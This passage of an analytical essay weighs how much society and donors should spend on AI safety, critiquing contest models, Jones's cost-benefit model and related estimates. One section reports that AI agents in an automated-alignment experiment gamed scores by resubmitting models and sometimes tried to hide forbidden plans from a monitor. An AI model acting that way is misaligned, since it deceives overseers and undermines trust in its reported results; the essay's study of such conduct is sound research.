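| 99 | 1% | 0.0099 |

As kC rises from 1 to 99, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 25. A wider gap therefore makes the next safety dollar less valuable, because a little more safety work hardly changes the odds when safety is very far behind. People who cite the ratio usually mean that a wider gap makes the next dollar more valuable.

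Below kC = 1 the effect reverses, and more AI investment makes safety work more valuable. We can't work out from spending figures which side of that threshold we are on, because they contain no information about k. If k were 1, a 400 to 1 ratio of AI investment to safety funding would mean that the chance of a good outcome was one in 401. Someone who accepts Hilton's guess of a 10% chance of catastrophe must think that k is about 1/3,600. For them, doubling AI investment raises the value of the next safety dollar by about 65%, whereas for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, it lowers that value by about 45%.

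Under this formula, the value of the next unit of safety effort is P(1 − P)/S, where P is the chance of a good outcome. This is the logarithmic rule's s/R with P(1 − P) in place of s. But P changes as the safety field grows, and when P is small this almost cancels the diminishing returns. Starting from S = 1 and kC = 99, a sevenfold increase in safety effort lowers the value of the next unit only from 0.0099 to 0.0088. If capabilities effort also triples, the value drops to 0.0032. A pessimist who accepted this contest model would therefore conclude that safety dollars had lost about two thirds of their value since 2024, nearly all of it because capabilities effort grew.

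In this contest, P depends only on the ratio of S to C, so doubling safety effort has the same effect on P as halving capabilities effort, as *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* supposed. If AI spending is 400 times safety spending, an extra dollar of safety spending offsets an extra $400 of AI spending.

Published models of AI races use similar formulas, but the opponents are usually rival developers or countries. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) sets a developer's chance of winning equal to its performance divided by the total performance of all developers, and treats safety separately, as the chance of avoiding disaster if that developer wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries similarly, and assumes that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an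 older model by Armstrong and colleagues in which firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which pushes competitors to do the same. These models mainly explain why developers neglect safety, and they lend little support to modelling S and C as direct competitors.

One of them, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also casts doubt on treating S and C as independent. It studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the size of the market, since firms can spend the extra resources on speed or safety. A larger AI budget therefore doesn't necessarily increase C while leaving S unchanged.

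### A required share

Safety work might instead have to reach some fraction of AI development before it achieves much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that has a condition of this kind. In this model, a developer is safe only if its "safety range", the most capable AI it could handle safely, stays above the most capable AI it has built, so progress on capabilities raises the standard that safety has to meet.

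Suppose the required share is 10% of research spending, and leading companies spend $100 billion a year on research. Safety work would then require $10 billion a year. Raising safety spending from $1.78 billion to $2.78 billion would achieve nothing unless that growth attracted the rest of the money. If companies doubled their research budgets, the requirement would rise to $20 billion.

Nobody knows the required share, though, so even a small increase in safety spending has some chance of being enough. If every share from zero to 50% is equally likely to be the threshold, an extra $1 billion adds two percentage points to the chance of success. After the companies double their budgets, the same $1 billion adds only one. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, with each tenfold range equally likely, every doubling of safety spending adds about ten percentage points, however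 much the companies spend. In that case, more AI investment lowers the chance of success but doesn't change the value of the next safety dollar. Cotton-Barratt's argument about a problem of unknown difficulty has the same structure.

Shares also matter in Gan's papers, but without a threshold. He assumes that safety knowledge grows with the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety, not with the amount. A lab that doubles its computing power every six months must therefore double its safety computing as often to keep learning about safety at the same rate, and a donor who pays for a fixed number of chips would buy less and less progress. In the baseline, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% by about 60%. The first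 few percentage points add the most, contrary to the idea that small additions achieve little.

### A task with a fixed cost

Some safety problems may cost the same to solve however large the AI industry becomes. A proof that a training method keeps a model honest would be no harder to find if ten times as many data centres used the method. AI investment affects only how soon such a problem must be solved. A field that spends $2 billion a year can finish a $10 billion task in five years, but if investment leads to dangerous systems after three years, the field will have done only 60% of the work.

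*'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends a model by the economist Charles Jones, makes nearly this assumption. It assumes that the yearly risk from AI falls by about 10% for each year that society pauses to work on safety, however much AI companies have invested. A five-year pause would then cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. The post warns against taking such numbers literally.

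A general method for detecting deception may have a fixed cost, but evaluations must be redone for each new model, and monitoring costs grow with use. The spending ratio is therefore more informative about evaluation and monitoring than about basic research.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and 24 co-authors, including several of the best-known researchers in AI, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that bigger models and more computing power would not solve the problems in these areas, that the problems were unlikely to disappear as AI became more capable, and that few people had worked on many of them. They also thought that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

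These are reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the share should be a third instead of a tenth or a half. The paper describes the share as comparable to funding for capabilities, so the figure reads more like a call for rough parity than the result of a calculation. If research spending totals $100 billion, as assumed, a third would be about $33 billion, or 19 times the philanthropic grants expected for 2026. That money would also cover more than work on severe harm, since the paper's list includes reducing bias and representing the values of different populations.

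Companies have shown little sign of moving towards the target of a third. The month *Science* published the call, OpenAI disbanded the team it had promised 20% of its computing power. Anthropic's 6% for one week in 2026 is less than a fifth of the target, although it measures computing power instead of money and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic also wrote in its filing that it had delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays cost it revenue but wouldn't show in a research budget. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and independent audits but sets no minimum for safety research.

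AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. At least 70% would serve customers. At the 25% level, this would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, which is much stricter than requiring a third of the research budget to go to safety. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code, because regulators would struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety would then be giving that work to its competitors. The group still assumes that the computing power used for safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of the total to capabilities research would.

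A minimum safety share may not be enough if companies can still race. In Gan's race model, a 25% safety share for every lab cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule that limits capabilities research cuts it to 4.1%, much further, because it slows the labs down and gives safety research more time. The 75% comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and none of these numbers is a forecast.

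### Safety spending in other industries

A benchmark from aviation, nuclear power or medicine would be useful, but sound figures for the share of spending that goes to safety are hard to find, partly because these industries build safety into ordinary work. A clinical trial, for example, tests a drug's safety and effectiveness on the same patients, so any split of its budget between the two is arbitrary.

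The better-documented comparisons are between safety rules. Bengio and colleagues note that companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will stay within acceptable limits. AI Futures Project cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Its own example for AI allows each company a risk of about 1% a month, which is roughly 14,000 times as high per hour, for a much worse outcome. This strongly suggests that AI lacks aviation's safety standards, but it doesn't show how much to spend on safety, because a strict limit could be cheap to meet in one industry and impossible in another.

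### Protective technology first

Differential technological development is the idea, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Even if somebody will eventually build a dangerous technology, it can matter whether the protective one comes first. For example, a method for detecting engineered viruses does more good if it exists before the tools for making them.

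Gan's work on computing power shows why the timing of AI safety work could matter. In his 18-month scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of capability progress, which takes only the last three months, and safety knowledge reduces all the danger still ahead. If customers give up some computing power for safety at a steady rate, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If they give up services of the same total value but the labs concentrate the safety work early, it falls to 51%. Slowing capabilities research can also help if the labs learn something in the extra time. Otherwise, it increases the danger, because people are exposed for longer to models that are already risky.

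IFP, a think tank, proposes incentives that would apply if automated AI research passed a risk threshold. They would move resources from the risky research to safety, to making society more resilient, or to wider use of existing AI.

A single research project can advance both safety and capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends projects that improve safety relative to general capabilities and, as a precaution, advises avoiding side effects on capabilities altogether. In the contest formula, though, those side effects matter less when the funding gap is wide. At 400 to 1, a dollar of safety work does net harm only if it advances capabilities as much as $400 of ordinary AI spending, though a single popular technique could do that.

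The usual reply to differential development is that capabilities progress gives safety researchers better tools. Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research needs close contact with the most advanced systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's AI agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety task. If tools made safety effort more productive in exact proportion to C, the contest formula would become SC/(SC + kC). C would cancel out, so the size of AI investment would not affect the odds. If productivity rose only with the square root of C, a hundredfold increase in AI investment would worsen the odds as much as a tenfold increase does without the tools.

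Safety researchers' need for access to advanced models is a weaker reason to build the next ones quickly, since they could study existing models for longer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself wants the option of slowing development so that alignment research can keep up. People disagree more about when to use the extra time. AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and the models can help with alignment, while Gan's calculations favour early safety spending. But Gan assumes in his baseline that stronger models don't make safety research more productive, and his case for early spending fails if they raise its productivity fast enough.

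## Estimates of how much society should spend

Anyone who says that society spends too little on AI safety needs an estimate of the right amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates it for the United States, using the value of life that government agencies use when writing rules on road safety and pollution.

### The rough calculation

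Those agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). Because the money would protect all their remaining years, people could spread the cost over two decades, at $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified. This assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, people should be willing to pay less.

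Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, losing nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was fairly short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues found that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a higher death rate of 0.44%.

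### The model

In the model, a typical American divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life if extinction doesn't happen. The discount factor β makes the future count slightly less. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending more on safety means consuming less during those years in return for a better chance of surviving them. The baseline gives no weight to the lives of people not yet born.

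Spending lowers the risk along this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything on reducing it. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of the risk, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ)δ₀. The parameter α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

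In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and ξ is 0.5. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so he varies the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99. He also varies the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Share of removable risk removed |
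|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| One fifth of risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Four fifths removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
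| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

The best amount to spend is below the baseline if spending is less effective, because the money achieves less, but also if it is more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit.

Sometimes the best amount is zero. In the model this happens, approximately, when

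ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

where T is the length of the period in years and willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income. By the end of the decade, after allowing for ageing and discounting, a life is worth about 120 years' consumption. Half of a 1% risk to it is worth 0.6 years. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. But if only a tenth of the risk were removable, or if ξ were 0.1, it would fall to 0.6 and the model would recommend spending nothing. A baseline risk of 0.1% would have the same result.

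Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from his ranges. Without counting future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so a smaller programme was best in under 2% of them. When he counted a future generation as large as the present one, the share of runs at 1% or more rose to 84.2%. With risks of up to 10% instead of 2%, it was 86.5%.

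Jones softened the wording of this conclusion between drafts. In the abstract of his January 2025 draft, he called it "optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. By March, he had changed the abstract to say only that such spending "can be justified".

### The cost of a ten-year programme

These results don't fit the rough calculation. By that calculation, removing a 1% risk is worth about 5% of GDP a year for two decades. Yet when the danger comes after 20 years, the model's recommended spending is 10.2% of GDP a year, which removes only 0.38 percentage points of the risk.

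The baseline has the same problem. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would remove half of that, which is 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which costs about $134,000 a person for a risk reduction worth about $33,000.

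The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his formula for the best amount to spend counts only one year of the consumption given up, although the sacrifice lasts ten years. Counting the full cost divides the benefit of each dollar by ten. In the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending then brings benefits worth about 42 cents instead of about $4.20, so the best amount to spend is zero.

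The same is true of every other case in the table that counts only people alive today, although the case with more effective spending comes close, at 98 cents. The case with a future generation still supports spending about 5% of GDP. By a rough recalculation, about one in six of the random runs would support any spending, instead of two in three. If the risk could be as high as 10%, about half would.

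With the full cost counted and the other baseline values unchanged, spending is still worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP, the figure Jones gives for a 1% risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who expects a risk of that size within the next decade can therefore still reach his conclusion.

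His assumption about effectiveness may also be too pessimistic for a small field. A year's GDP is about $29 trillion, and on his curve the thousandth billion dollars achieves only about 2% less than the first. The curve therefore has hardly any easy early gains, whereas the logarithmic rule implies large ones. If the first few billion dollars achieve much more per dollar than the next trillion, modest spending could be worthwhile even at a risk of 1%.

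### Government spending on catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use more favourable estimates of effectiveness. They argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter.

They start with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They assume such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. The average American's chance of dying in one within a decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

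They then list measures the government could fund, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, stronger arms control, and research on AI alignment and governance. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That cut would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets all the benefits ten years later. Discounting the benefits at 7% a year reduces their value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

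Most of these choices make the measures look worse than they probably are. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in ways we are uncertain about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar, which seems reasonable for such a long list, but they don't derive the figure from evidence about the individual measures. If the true figure were below about 0.06 percentage points, the list would fail their main test.

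This assumption accounts for much of the difference from the recalculated version of Jones's baseline. On his curve, spending $400 billion would lower an American's chance of death by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume 0.055 points, nearly 12 times as much. Part of this difference could be because pandemics are easier to prevent than AI disasters.

Their list is mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the about $320 billion in itemised costs. That is $1 billion a year, less than the $1.78 billion that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The chapter makes a strong case for spending more on catastrophic risks in general, but these figures can't show that AI safety is still short of money. The $10 billion is a guess at what some useful AI work would cost, not an upper limit on what would be worth spending.

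Shulman and Thornley also explain why they don't rest their case on longtermism, the view that it is especially important to make humanity's long-term future go well. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice today would be worth a tiny reduction in risk. Voters wouldn't accept such sacrifices, and a government that tried to impose them would soon lose support. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley think this would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

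### How effective a programme would have to be

Since nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk, another approach is to calculate how effective it would have to be to pay for itself. RAND, an American research organisation, took this approach in a March 2026 study. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

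On Shulman and Thornley's conservative numbers, cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. A $10 billion programme would therefore break even if it cut that chance by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies that the risk from AI is about 1% a decade, so the programme would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. On Jones's baseline curve, it would achieve only about a seventh of the reduction it needs to break even.

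The research needs to reduce the risk by only one part in 700 to break even, but it could also increase the risk. If it led companies to release a dangerous model early, and this raised the risk by 1 in 65,000, the expected harm would equal the programme's entire cost. A low break-even point makes it easy to justify a programme that works, but it doesn't help a government tell whether a particular programme will work.

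Preventing smaller accidents could also cover the cost. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a regular part of economic life and reduce the technology's benefits. He cites scenarios costing from millions to billions of dollars. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself by preventing ten accidents that would each have cost $1 billion, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. However, some of that work would be ordinary product reliability, which most counts of AI safety spending leave out.

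According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on all non-defence AI research and development in its 2025 financial year. A $10 billion programme would cost about as much as three years of that spending, and spending 1% of GDP every year would cost nearly 90 times the 2025 amount annually.

### "Underfunded by more than 3 OOMs"

A much simpler version of Jones's results has reached people who give to AI safety. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so a factor of more than 1,000), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) puts Jones's answer at between 1% and 8% of US GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The post compares this with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount.

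Eight per cent of US GDP is about $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion. The 1% and 8% figures also aren't the ends of a range. The average across Jones's runs is 8.1%, and about two thirds of the runs reach 1%. A true range would start at zero. The spending figure is also out of date. One per cent of GDP is about 160 times the $1.78 billion in spending expected for 2026, which is still a huge gap but no longer a thousandfold one.

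A more serious weakness is that Jones assumes how effective the spending is instead of measuring it. The post doesn't mention this, although in his model, the optimal spending is zero if money has little effect on the risk. The mismatch of units also weakens the post's conclusion. Evidence that safety work lowers the risk would help more in determining the size of the shortfall than a better estimate of the value of a life.

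Even a correct estimate of the shortfall wouldn't give the value of a donor's next dollar, which also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose society spends $100 million a year and ought to spend $290 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does about 2,900 times as much good as the last dollar worth spending. But Jones's curve is almost straight at first, so the next dollar does only slightly more good than the ones that follow it. Even by his original formula, the first dollar brings only about $4.20 in benefits, although he recommends spending trillions. Ideal spending could be thousands of times current spending in both cases, while the value of the next dollar differs by a factor of several hundred.

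These estimates are also for a whole society, which can build new institutions over many years, whereas a donor depends on projects that can use the money now. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is underfunded relative to the risks, "so adding funding to known opportunities is still very impactful". It may well be right, but the support for this claim is its knowledge of those opportunities, from assessing many projects, rather than the size of the shortfall.

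A commenter on the post objected to the value Jones placed on a life. If charities that GiveWell recommends can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, paying up to $10 million to save an American looks like a bad deal. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers and so used the standards they already use. This defends the paper's choice, but it doesn't justify using the results to advise donors. Shulman and Thornley's list costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. Counting lives saved worldwide, the cost is about $80,000 each, still 16 times the $5,000 figure. A government can have good reason to fund the list even if a donor who cares equally about everyone alive today would do more good by giving elsewhere.

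The post also compares two different kinds of cost, since the $100 million is money for safety work, while the 4% of GDP in Jones's comparison with Covid-19 was mostly lost output. If a government slowed AI development to reduce the risk and the delay cost 1% of GDP in lost growth, the country would give up $290 billion a year that a total of safety grants would not include. Shulman and Thornley mention slowing dangerous technologies by paying researchers large salaries to do other things, though they class this among the options that come at extreme cost to people alive today.

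Jones assumes that AI will be developed and deals with slowing or stopping it in other papers, but he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. One percent of US GDP equals 40% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet plan to invest in 2026. A tax that raised this much would probably slow AI development considerably, so it could lower the risk even if the research it paid for achieved nothing.

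## Whether safety work lowers risk

A field's small size is a reason to join it only if extra work makes a catastrophe less likely. Jones assumed how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured it. A catastrophe from AI would happen at most once, and we can't compare our history with one in which the safety work wasn't done.

If safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 9%, even a donor who could wait for the outcome would learn almost nothing about whether the work helped. The chance of a safe century would be 91% with the work and 90% without it. A donor who started out 50% confident that the work helped would be 50.3% confident after a safe century.

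Evidence on whether safety work lowers risk has to come from intermediate results, such as whether a training method reduces how often a model gives deceptive answers in a test. Even when the result is good, the work may not lower risk, because the test may not measure what it is meant to, the improvement may disappear in later models, or the company might have made the same improvement anyway.

### Automated research on known failures

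In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a small open model, including lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (jailbreaks). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents then saw how the retrained model scored on three to five public benchmarks (standard tests), read each other's results and tried again.

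The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the methods closed 26% to 96% of it, depending on the failure.

To guard against misleading gains, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, maths or following instructions. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models improved on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and in the simulated conversations for almost all of them.

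For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per proposal. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably contributed.

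Anthropic's headline comparison overstates the agents' advantage over humans. In it, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average for six researchers. The best automated method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The costs may matter more to a donor than the contest. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost up to $960, not counting the chips for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. So for this kind of research, money now buys many more experiments than it used to, and one more person with ideas may add little.

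Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to one that people use. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker than it looks because the agent was optimising for the simulated conversations, which had been an independent check in the main experiments.

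The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. But the monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

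An earlier version of the report had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title includes the words "well-characterized", which is an important restriction because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. On these tasks, automated researchers could produce convincing work containing systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. People would then be confident that a dangerous model was safe, which could be worse than knowing they had failed.

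The experiment is good evidence that researchers can reduce known failures cheaply, at least in small models. It is much weaker evidence that they can reduce failures that nobody has seen yet or that appear only in more capable models. Most estimates of existential risk are based on those failures.

### A case of outside pressure on a company

Policy work sometimes leads to a change that anyone can check. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the deal, and they hired their own financial advisers to examine it. Under the final terms, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, up from the 10–20% originally proposed. OpenAI also kept its charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence.

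The attorneys general also gained continuing oversight. They can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any change that might undermine their monitoring. The agreement with California is binding.

This clearly changed what OpenAI did, but its effect on risk is guesswork. Regular meetings won't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model unless the officials learn of the danger and have the power to act. The attorneys general also used legal powers over charities that they would have had without any AI safety field, so we can't credit safety advocates with the whole result. The larger stake does leave the OpenAI Foundation with more money to give away, and some of it is now going to AI safety.

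### Safety scores that rise on their own

A model's safety score can improve without anyone doing safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how common this is. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths into a single capability score, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.

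They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on overseeing very capable AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
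| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
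| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely tracked capability. Many of these correlations were higher than the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they point out that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety work.

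The best reply is that a benchmark can track capability and still measure something valuable. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this but conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models improve. Donors have the same reason to fund those problems, since paying for an improvement that would have happened anyway does little good. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, at the bottom of the table, are more promising targets because both got worse as models became more capable.

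The correlations also compare different models, so they can't show whether a particular safety method works. To test a method, a researcher can apply it to one model and check that the model's general abilities haven't changed much. Chen and colleagues did this, so their gains can't come from using a bigger or more capable model.

Later work supports the idea that safety and capability do not always improve together. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), however, reports that adjusting a model's internal representations while it was answering raised the share of honest answers on this benchmark from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. *Beyond the Leaderboard*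 (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general progress.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, matched tests of reasoning more closely than it matched other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

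Tests of AI agents have similar problems. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels them safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. The tests measure different things, so their results should differ somewhat, but a buyer who saw only one of these scores could easily choose the wrong model.

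### Training on human feedback

Safety research can also do harm by making AI more useful, and so more profitable. Training models on human feedback is the usual example. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defended it soon after ChatGPT came out, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involve people judging what a model does, so somebody had to get this working before trying anything more ambitious. He also thought the method mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. But he didn't claim that all work on human feedback helps with alignment.

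A critic commented on Christiano's post that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Under the contest formula, $10 billion of capabilities research would cancel out roughly $180 million of safety work if research spending on AI is 56 times safety spending. That is more than three times what Hilton thought the whole field received in 2020, though both the formula and the $10 billion are speculative.

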